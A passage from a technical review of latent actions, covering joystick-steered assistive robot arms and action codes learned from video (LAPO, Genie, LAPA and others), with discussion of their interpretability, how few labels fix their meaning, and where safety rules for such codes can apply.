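where α sets how much the robot helps and c contains both the state and the robot's estimates b. While the robot was unsure of the goal, the joystick mainly controlled reaching. Once it was confident, the same pushes controlled finer movements such as cutting and scooping. With this combination, people finished sooner and spent less time without touching the joystick. They also turned the fork to scoop the marshmallow through icing, whereas people with direct control and the same automatic help kept it in the stabbing position throughout.

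But the effect of a push now depends on the robot's confidence as well as the arm's position, and the user can't see that confidence. Losey and colleagues simulated users who headed for the wrong cup and then changed their minds. Once the robot was confident about the wrong cup, often no input would take the arm to the right one. The researchers fixed this by also training the decoder to keep movements towards every goal available.

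The two disabled participants, who had a combined five years of experience with assistive arms, controlled the robot from home over a video link. One found the joystick directions a little confusing at first but "really, really intuitive" after a minute or two. The reduction in time can't be credited to latent actions alone, because the researchers combined them with automatic help but provided no such help with direct control.

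### Letting each person choose the directions

None of these studies asked people to predict what a joystick push would do before they made it. Li, Losey and colleagues (2020) came closest in *Learning User-Preferred Mappings for Intuitive Robot Control*, where participants watched the arm make a movement and then gave the joystick input they would use to produce it.

From these answers, a network f learns to translate a joystick input h into a latent action, z = f(h,s), while the decoder stays the same. Since nobody wants to label hundreds of movements, the training objective adds three expectations that people have of most controls:

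L = L_sup + λ₁L_prop + λ₂L_reverse + λ₃L_con.

L_sup is the distance between where the person meant the arm to go and where it went. The other three terms penalise the mapping if half a push doesn't give half the movement, if the opposite push doesn't undo a movement, or if a push has different effects in nearby states. The system can calculate these terms for unlabelled movements. In a simulation, training on ten labelled movements and 1,000 unlabelled ones was nearly as accurate as training on 1,000 labelled ones.

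Ten volunteers then tried the method on a real arm. They labelled 7 movements for steering around an obstacle, 10 for pouring into two bowls, and 30 for picking up a cup and pouring from it. With the personal mapping, tasks took less time and the arm's paths were shorter than with either the original mapping or one trained on the labels alone. People also spent less of their time undoing movements, and they rated the personal mapping higher on every question. They mostly pushed the joystick straight up, down, left or right with the original mapping, but used its full range with their own.

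In the worst cases with the mapping trained on labels alone, participants couldn't get around the obstacle because no input moved the arm in the direction they wanted. The decoder may still have been able to produce that movement from a latent action that f never output.

Time spent undoing movements is a rough measure of failed predictions because it also includes slips and changes of mind. The labels could provide a better measure, since each movement came from a known z. Comparing that z with the person's answer would show how well people guess the original mapping, and asking again after some practice would show whether they had learned it.

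### Adding words to the joystick

A decoder given only the arm's state can't determine whether someone reaching for a milk jug wants to pour from it or push it aside. *LILA* (Karamcheti, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) lets the user type an instruction, which changes what the joystick does. After "grab the cereal bowl", for instance, one axis might control the distance to the bowl and the other the angle of the gripper. The instruction names the task but doesn't label the joystick's two directions.

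Before using an instruction, LILA replaces it with the most similar sentence from its training data. For example, it replaced "Yellow in purple" with an instruction to put the yellow banana in the purple basket. It matched the user's sentence to the right task every time for four of the five tasks and 67% of the time for the fifth, pouring into a bowl. But it also matches a request for something the robot has never learned to a sentence from the training data.

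Ten students each tried two of the five tasks with LILA, with direct control and with a robot that followed their instruction by itself. LILA had significantly higher success rates than both, though it had 15 demonstrations per task and the autonomous robot had 30. Users also moved the arm more smoothly with LILA than with direct control. The researchers left a version without language out of the study because they couldn't make progress on any task when they tried it themselves.

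Many participants also wanted to correct the arm as it moved, with comments such as "a little to the right". *No, to the Right* (2023) is about language corrections of this kind.

### Steering behaviour that the robot discovered

All these decoders learned from demonstrations, so somebody had already chosen movements worth making. Mehta, Parekh and Losey (2021), in *Learning Latent Actions without Human Demonstrations*, trained one on behaviour that the robot discovered for itself, which makes their study the closest to skill discovery. In simulation, the robot earned the reward

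log ‖s_O − s_O^k‖ − (distance to the nearest object),

where s_O describes the positions of the objects and s_O^k is one of the most similar arrangements it has recently produced. It therefore learned to reach objects and move them into unfamiliar positions. The researchers recorded this behaviour and trained an encoder and decoder on it as before.

The researchers first tested the decoder with a simulated operator that always chose the best available input. In four tasks, such as opening a drawer, the operator got closer to the goal with this decoder than with decoders trained on movements that people had demonstrated by hand. In another test, the robot had learned to reach only two of three cups. This kind of operator shows which movements a decoder makes possible, but a person still has to find them.

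Ten people then used the system to clear clutter, pull a bowl closer, pour from a container and throw the container away. They finished faster than with direct control and changed direction less often, even though the objects were in new places. The participants' ratings were inconclusive. Mehta and colleagues believe that unexpected behaviours confused people. For example, the robot had learned to push objects off the table, which earns a high reward because it greatly changes the objects' positions.

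### A simpler decoder

The most recent of these studies deserves the most weight, since it comes from a different laboratory and contradicts part of the earlier work. Przystupa and colleagues argue that the usual decoder is too unpredictable. In theirs, a network uses the state to choose a matrix H(s), and the joint velocities are

a = H(s) z.

In any given state, half a push gives half the speed, and no push gives no movement. The researchers also prove that an opposite push brings the arm back towards where it started. If the arm moves from s to s′ under z and then receives −z, its remaining distance from s is

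‖(H(s) − H(s′))z‖ ≤ L ‖z‖ ‖s′ − s‖,

where L limits how quickly H can change. With L = 1 and a push of 0.5, the opposite push undoes at least half the movement. This holds even in positions that the demonstrations never covered. The proof leaves out a step that keeps the two joystick directions distinct, but measurements on the real arm with that step included agreed with it.

Thirteen people used the arm to clear a table and to move a bottle. They succeeded at moving the bottle significantly more often with the new decoder than with the usual one or with fixed directions. Another 14 people tried to pick up a cup of beans, pour the beans into a bowl and put the cup back. For this task, the researchers improved the usual decoder by training it to be proportional and reversible. People could generally pick up the cup with the improved decoder, but they struggled to pour. Their success rate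 was lower and their reported workload was higher than with either the new decoder or ordinary modes.

Success rates didn't differ significantly between the new decoder and ordinary mode switching, even though people switched modes almost 18 times per trial. The earlier advantage of latent actions over direct control therefore doesn't hold for every task or decoder. Przystupa and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have included extra rules to compensate for the usual decoder's weaknesses.

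### New states, long tasks and onlookers

People can learn to use some codes without names, often after five minutes of practice or less. Their skill depends on the arm staying near the demonstrated states. In the apple-pie study, one participant accidentally turned the arm upside down while pouring flour and couldn't bring it back. Some participants who used the ordinary decoder to move the bottle reached positions where every input seemed to take the gripper further away. Losey and colleagues recommend switching to direct control for an unfamiliar task, recording it and retraining the decoder. They warn that new latent actions might override old ones, forcing people to relearn directions they already knew.

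The evidence on long tasks is mixed. Latent actions saved time in making the apple pie, which took many steps. With LILA, success fell steeply between carrying an object to its target and completing the task, which Karamcheti and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of fine control. Precise movements may therefore be a bigger problem than the number of steps. Nobody practiced with a controller for more than eight minutes, so the results don't show how much people would remember the next day.

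Latent actions are harder for an onlooker to interpret than for the person steering. The person steering can push the joystick slightly, see how the arm moves and correct it, without knowing where the arm will be in ten seconds. An onlooker who reads "up for three seconds" in a joystick log can't tell whether the arm reached, cut or poured without also knowing the arm's state. A computer with the state and the decoder could draw the arm's path from the log. None of these studies tested onlookers.

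Karamcheti and colleagues call the behaviour interpretable because people quickly grasp how to control it, and they note that users can stop steering if the robot does something unsafe. People's quick grasp of the controls is evidence of interpretability only for the person holding the joystick. Releasing the joystick also may not stop the arm. In the bottle task, the usual decoder could move the arm with the joystick at rest because its network adds constants that don't depend on the input. A designer can fix this with a rule that sends no command when the joystick is centred.

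## Which lessons hold for latent actions learned from video

Latent action models trained on video learn without any record of the commands, unlike the decoders on assistive arms. Their codes, like DIAYN's skills, come without names, but the models are trained differently enough that lessons about skills may not apply to them.

### LAPO, Genie and LAPA

In *Learning to Act without Actions* (2023), Schmidt and Jiang trained LAPO on recordings of expert play in 16 simple video games, with a separate model for each game. LAPO's inverse model labels each move with a code from a limited list. A policy then learns to choose the codes that match the expert's moves, and a decoder turns these codes into button presses. After four million steps of further practice, LAPO's agents matched the expert's performance, while agents that started from scratch reached 44% of it.

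Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, trained a much larger model on 30,000 hours of internet videos of platform games. They limited it to eight codes so that people could play with it. A player supplies a starting picture and picks a number from 0 to 7, and Genie generates the next frame. The player doesn't know at first what each number does, but the researchers found that each number kept its meaning from one picture to another. They compare learning the codes to learning the buttons on a new controller.

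*Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (Ye, Jang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LAPA, which uses latent action codes to pretrain a model for robot control. An inverse model compares two frames a fixed interval apart and produces a code of four symbols, each with eight possible values, for 4,096 possible codes. A vision-language model then learns to predict the code from an image and a written instruction. The researchers then replace the layer that outputs codes with one that outputs robot movements, and train the model on a small set of labelled recordings. After pretraining on a large collection of robot videos, LAPA succeeded in 50.1% of trials on a real robot arm. OpenVLA, pretrained on the same collection with its action labels, succeeded in 43.9%.

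Later systems use more varied video. For *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on general internet footage, including people dancing and cars entering the frame. A limited list of codes couldn't capture a man walking into a room, so they used codes made of 128 numbers. They limited how much information each code could carry by adding noise or pushing most of its numbers towards zero. They then trained a small network to turn a robot's known commands into these codes. Using this network, the model planned robot movements almost as well as models trained on labelled data from the same tasks.

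### How these codes differ from skill codes

A DIAYN agent can run a code and see what happens, whereas a latent action model only has recordings of what others chose to do. This is a particular problem when the recorded behaviour is predictable. If every driver in a set of videos brakes at red lights, the forward model can learn that cars slow down at red lights, so the code doesn't have to represent braking. In *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025) found in a simulation that codes held less information about the actions as the recorded behaviour became more predictable. They suggest supplementing expert recordings with more exploratory ones. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) proposes using recordings of several known people, because differences in what they do in the same situation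 can reveal the actions.

DIAYN rewards codes that are easy to tell apart, but distinct codes help a latent action model only if they improve its predictions. In the extreme case where the state fully determines the action, the forward model can predict without the code, so every action can get the same code (Lachapelle, 2025, *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*). The result resembles the collapse of a skill repertoire, but the cause is different.

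The codes also cover much less time than skills, usually only a few frames, so one code might stand for "left" but not for "fetch the cup".

Finally, a change in the picture may have nothing to do with the person or robot of interest. When Ye and colleagues trained LAPA on videos of people handling objects, some codes stood for movements of the camera. Zhang and colleagues explain why with a simplified model in which every network is linear. If q is the change that the agent causes and ε is every other change, the training error is

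E‖(BD − I)(q + ε)‖²,

where D turns the change into a code, B turns the code back into a change, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a change as it is. Nothing in this formula separates q from ε. The best code keeps whichever changes vary most, as principal component analysis does.

For example, suppose a robot arm's movements have a variance of 1, passing traffic has a variance of 4, and the code is a single number. Leaving out the arm gives an error of 1 and leaving out the traffic gives an error of 4, so the code will describe the traffic. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, other agents' movements had four times the variance of the controllable changes. The code captured these movements first and included them at every code size. Wayfarer reduced a similar problem by predicting its own joystick actions, but unlabelled video has no record of actions to predict.

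### Accurate predictions without a clear meaning

A high training score doesn't show that a skill's code has a describable meaning, and experiments support the same conclusion for latent actions. In the clearest test, Lee, Cho and colleagues (*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, 2026) used pairs of recordings in which two different robots make the same movement. They gave LAPA's inverse model a current frame of robot A and a next frame of robot B, then gave the forward model the resulting code and the frame of robot A. If the code described only the movement, the forward model would predict robot A in its new position.

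Instead, the prediction looked like robot B. It scored 7.3 decibels below an ordinary prediction when compared with robot A's real next frame, or about five times the squared error, but only 1.9 decibels below when compared with robot B's next frame. The code had therefore carried information about the next frame's appearance. A LAPA code has 4,096 possible values, so it holds at most 12 bits, which is far too little to store a picture but enough to indicate which of several robots is in it. Robots don't normally change into one another, so the test is better evidence that a code can carry this information than that codes typically do.

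Lee and colleagues also prove that, in the linear model, this happens even when training succeeds. If the background changes unpredictably, the forward model can get information about the next background only from the code, so every optimal code must contain some information about the background.

Codes from simpler footage are easier to interpret. Schmidt and Jiang drew two-dimensional maps of LAPO's codes and coloured each point by the button the expert had pressed. In seven of the 16 games, including Miner and Maze, the codes formed clear groups that matched the buttons. The groups were more fragmented in games such as CoinRun and Ninja, where the screen shows only part of the level. Schmidt and Jiang suspect that the codes there also describe the scenery that comes into view as the player moves. Even in some of the clear maps, a single action has several groups of codes. In BigFish, each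 action had four, probably because the same button has different effects in different parts of the game.

LAPA and Genie also have codes that simple words can describe. In LAPA, the code [1,1,3,2] moves the arm down and to the left for several kinds of robot. In a version of Genie trained on robot videos, three codes meant "down", "up" and "left" from each of three starting images. But the researchers chose these examples and named the codes after seeing the results, so nobody had to predict a movement from a code's name.

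A code may also contain the right information without being readable. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) trained LAOM, a modified LAPO, on four simulated robots with moving video backgrounds, a shaking camera and changing colours. They measured how well a linear formula could recover the true action from the code. Their changes improved this measure eightfold, partly by enlarging the code from 128 to 8,192 numbers, but the robots' performance at most doubled. Nikulin and colleagues explain that the larger codes also contain much that is unrelated to the robot's actions. This would also make the codes hard for a person to read.

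Comparing frames by their features instead of their pixels can help, to the extent that the features leave out the background. Lee and colleagues found that a model using features from DINOv2, an image-recognition network, attended to the objects being handled, while a pixel-based model often attended to the background.

### What a few labels can fix

With CSF, a few labelled movements can reveal what every code means if the theorem's assumptions hold. The linear model of Zhang and colleagues has a similar property. If the agent causes every change and the code has at least as many numbers as the action, the code contains all the information about the action. If actions and codes each have eight numbers and the code contains nothing about the current frame, eight labelled movements in independent directions would be enough to work out the map between them. Zhang and colleagues show that shifting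 both frames in the same random way during training can remove information about the current frame from the code.

Lachapelle proves a matching result for codes that come from a list. Under certain conditions, an ideal model gives each action one code of its own and uses that code in every state. One correct example of each action would then be enough to name all the codes in use. The main conditions are:

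- Each action's effect changes smoothly with the state.
- Different actions always have different effects.
- The states in which people take a given action form one connected region.
- Any two actions share at least some states.

Ordinary games can break these conditions. A character who runs left into a wall and one who stands still produce the same frames, so no code can distinguish the two actions. If a game has two levels with no states in between, code 1 can mean "left" in one level and "right" in the other. And if people never take two particular actions in the same state, the model can give both the same code, because the state alone determines which effect to predict.

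Small sets of labels have worked well in the following results. The last column gives the effect on performance, which also depends on factors other than what the codes mean.

| System | Labels | When training used them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | Fewer than 256 steps | After learning the codes | Matched agents trained from scratch for 4 million steps |
| Genie | 200 expert samples | After | Solved as many levels of CoinRun as a policy trained on the expert's real actions |
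| LAPA, pushing blocks in simulation | 1,000 recordings, about 0.5% | After | 62.0% success, against 15.6% without video and 77.0% with labels throughout |
| LAOM, with distractions | 2.5% of the data | During | Performance rose 4.2 times, to 44% of the level reached with every label |
| Linear simulation by Zhang and colleagues | 1% | During | Codes captured the actions despite strong interference |

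Nikulin and colleagues gave every method the same labels, so their gain came from using the labels earlier. Labels used only after training can only translate what the codes already contain, which is little help if the codes mostly describe a moving background. Labels used during training can change what the codes contain, much as SRSD's labels shape skills while the agent is still learning. They also made smaller codes practical. Shrinking LAOM's codes from 8,192 numbers to 64 reduced its performance by 63% without labels, but by only 16% with them.

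The labels don't have to be robot commands. *LAFP* (2026) lists alternatives such as written descriptions, the positions of a robot's joints, and optical flow, which estimates how each part of a picture moves. It also reports that studies consistently find significant gains when around 10% of the data is labeled. Lee and colleagues prove for linear models that any training target that stays the same when the background changes helps make codes consistent. They got matching results in experiments with non-linear networks on a small grid.

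With more labels, LAPO's decoder improved only up to a point, which was below the level that agents reached through further practice. Schmidt and Jiang think this is because the decoder receives the code without the state, and one code can stand for different actions in different states. More labels can't resolve that ambiguity unless the decoder also receives the state.

The second limit appears when the labels come from a new body. Nikulin and colleagues trained on videos of three simulated robots and used labels from a fourth. The labels made the codes more useful, but the result was no better than training on the fourth robot's labels alone. Good experimental evidence therefore supports the lesson that a small labelled set can fix a code's meaning within one environment, but the lesson did not hold in this test across bodies.

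### Rules for codes or for outcomes

Rules for skills can change the reward, limit the expected cost or remove a code from the list. Even with a list as short as Genie's eight codes, a ban on code 1 would block different movements in different places if the code meant "left" in one state and "right" in another, as in Lachapelle's example. In BigFish, where each action has four groups of codes, blocking one group would leave three others that do the same thing.

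Genie's result on CoinRun is evidence that some codes are more consistent. Its decoder received no information about the current picture and still matched the policy trained on real actions. But the same movement can have different consequences in different scenes. "Move left" is harmless over an empty table but may knock a glass near the edge to the floor.

Banning a code also works only if the codes control the robot. The survey *From Video to Control* (2026) notes that LAPA uses its codes mainly as a target for early training, not to control the finished robot. Ye and colleagues then replace the output layer, which leaves no code to block. Other systems keep the codes. *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026) feeds them directly into the part of the model that produces robot commands, so a designer could put a filter there.

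The experiments support one premise of the argument that designers should attach safety rules to outcomes, namely that a code's meaning can depend on the state. But the experiments measured prediction and task performance, not the effect of safety rules, so the conclusion still rests on an analogy with skills.

Latent action models make such rules convenient to apply, because the forward model can generate an image of a code's expected result before anything moves, and a person or program can check it. Ye and colleagues generated a sequence of images for the instruction "take the broccoli out of the pot". The arm reaches the broccoli and moves down to grab it, but the broccoli disappears as the arm moves away, so no one could use these images to check a rule about where the broccoli ends up. Bruce and colleagues also warn that Genie can generate unrealistic futures, so this kind of check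 would need a more reliable forward model.

### Putting codes in sequence

One option can follow another only if the second can start wherever the first ends. Latent action codes have no start conditions, and the forward model will produce a next frame for any code in any situation. For example, it could produce one for the code for closing a gripper when there is nothing to grasp.

Because each code lasts only a moment, the more immediate problem is that errors build up over a long sequence, as each predicted frame becomes the starting point for the next prediction. According to *ReLAP* (2026), most earlier methods train codes on individual changes, or to be easy to predict. ReLAP instead trains them to keep predicting well when the context is the model's own earlier predictions. This training takes more account of sequences, but it doesn't specify where a code should start.

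Some systems learn the order of codes from recordings. Moto, which *From Video to Control* describes, predicts each code from the instruction, the current image and the codes it has already produced. It can learn that "close the gripper" usually comes after "move down". But as with the recurring skills in Minecraft recordings, the usual order isn't necessarily required. Genie is also limited by its memory, which holds 16 frames at ten frames per second, or 1.6 seconds of play. A door might open only for a player who has picked up a key. If the player did so ten seconds earlier and the key is no longer visible, Genie can't determine whether the door should open.

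The closest evidence of a start-condition failure comes from LAPA's robot trials. When asked to pick up an object and place it in a sink, LAPA reached the object in 83% of trials, compared with 67% for OpenVLA, but completed the task less often than OpenVLA did. Most of its failures came from closing the gripper too early, which was the right next step started in the wrong state. This evidence is only indirect, because LAPA was producing robot movements instead of codes at that stage. Work on options makes it reasonable to infer that latent actions need start conditions, but experiments on latent actions have not yet established this.

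### Names after retraining

Genie's training objective doesn't favour any particular numbering of its eight action codes, so if code 3 means "jump" in one training run, it could mean something else in the next. The same eight meanings could return in any of 40,320 orders. Lachapelle's theorem doesn't fix the numbering even under ideal conditions, because it guarantees that each action has its own code but doesn't determine which one.

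Codes made of several numbers can vary between training runs in even more ways. METRA's codes can rotate from one run to the next. In the linear model, the numbers in a code can also be rescaled or mixed, because the prediction depends only on the product BD. Names for the individual numbers might therefore fit only one run.

Training on new footage can change which movements the codes represent. LAPA's codes learned from videos of a simulated table represented robot arm movements, while its codes learned from human videos also included camera movements. If Zhang and colleagues are right, adding enough shaky footage to a clean dataset could replace codes for hand movements with codes for the shaking.

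The conclusion that names don't carry over to a retrained model therefore rests mainly on theory, with indirect support from the differences between datasets. Renaming also takes less work than it does for DIAYN, where a person has to watch every skill again. After each training run, 200 new labelled samples might be enough to match Genie's codes to a game's buttons. LAPA's names are also somewhat stable within a single trained model, since the same code moved different robots in similar ways.

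### The case that video codes are easier to name

Latent actions are probably easier to interpret than discovered skills. Most videos of people show deliberate actions that have names, such as reaching, lifting and turning. DIAYN learns without such videos, so its codes may stand for twitches and falls. Latent actions should also be easier to label because each covers only one small movement, while a label for a long skill has to predict hundreds of steps.

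Several results fit this view. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) applied a code from one first-person video to another. The hand and object moved differently, while most of the scene stayed the same. Garrido and colleagues took a person's entry into the frame in one video and transferred it to another video. When Ye and colleagues trained LAPA only on videos of people, it succeeded in 34.0% of trials on a real robot, compared with 21.2% for a model without this training and 30.8% for a version of OpenVLA trained on labelled recordings of a different robot.

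The most direct measurement is in *CARE* (2026), where a network predicted the label of a simulated robot recording. With only the first frame, its accuracy was 31.0%. Adding nine LAPA codes raised accuracy to 64.1%, and adding nine of CARE's own codes raised it to 84.2%. The nine real frames gave 80.4%, so CARE's codes kept the information needed to predict the labels.

But these results are limited evidence about whether codes match human words. LAPT-Scale's test has only three examples. LAPA shows that human video is useful for training a robot, but codes can be useful without matching human words. Garrido and colleagues found that their codes mainly describe changes at particular places in the picture, relative to the camera. A code might move whatever is on the left of the screen, which could be a hand in one video and a dog in another.

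Direct evidence also suggests that video models don't naturally divide behaviour as people do. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) sorted the internal features of V-JEPA 2, a video model, into eight codes. Five categories of action, including the high jump, mostly shared the same code and differed only in how often the other codes appeared. V-JEPA 2 isn't a latent action model, but Garrido and colleagues built theirs on its features.

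Codes can be clearer when they span more than one step. In *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026), codes that span three steps revealed the current action better than codes that span one in all three sets of tasks, possibly because more of the action's effect had become visible. Nikulin and colleagues also doubled the quality of their codes by letting the inverse model compare frames up to ten steps apart.

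Short codes are probably easier to label, but their labels are less informative. "Down and to the left" could be part of wiping a table, pouring a drink or hitting someone. To tell these apart, a person needs to know what is in the scene and which codes come before and after. CARE's classifier also had this kind of context, since it received the first frame and nine consecutive codes.
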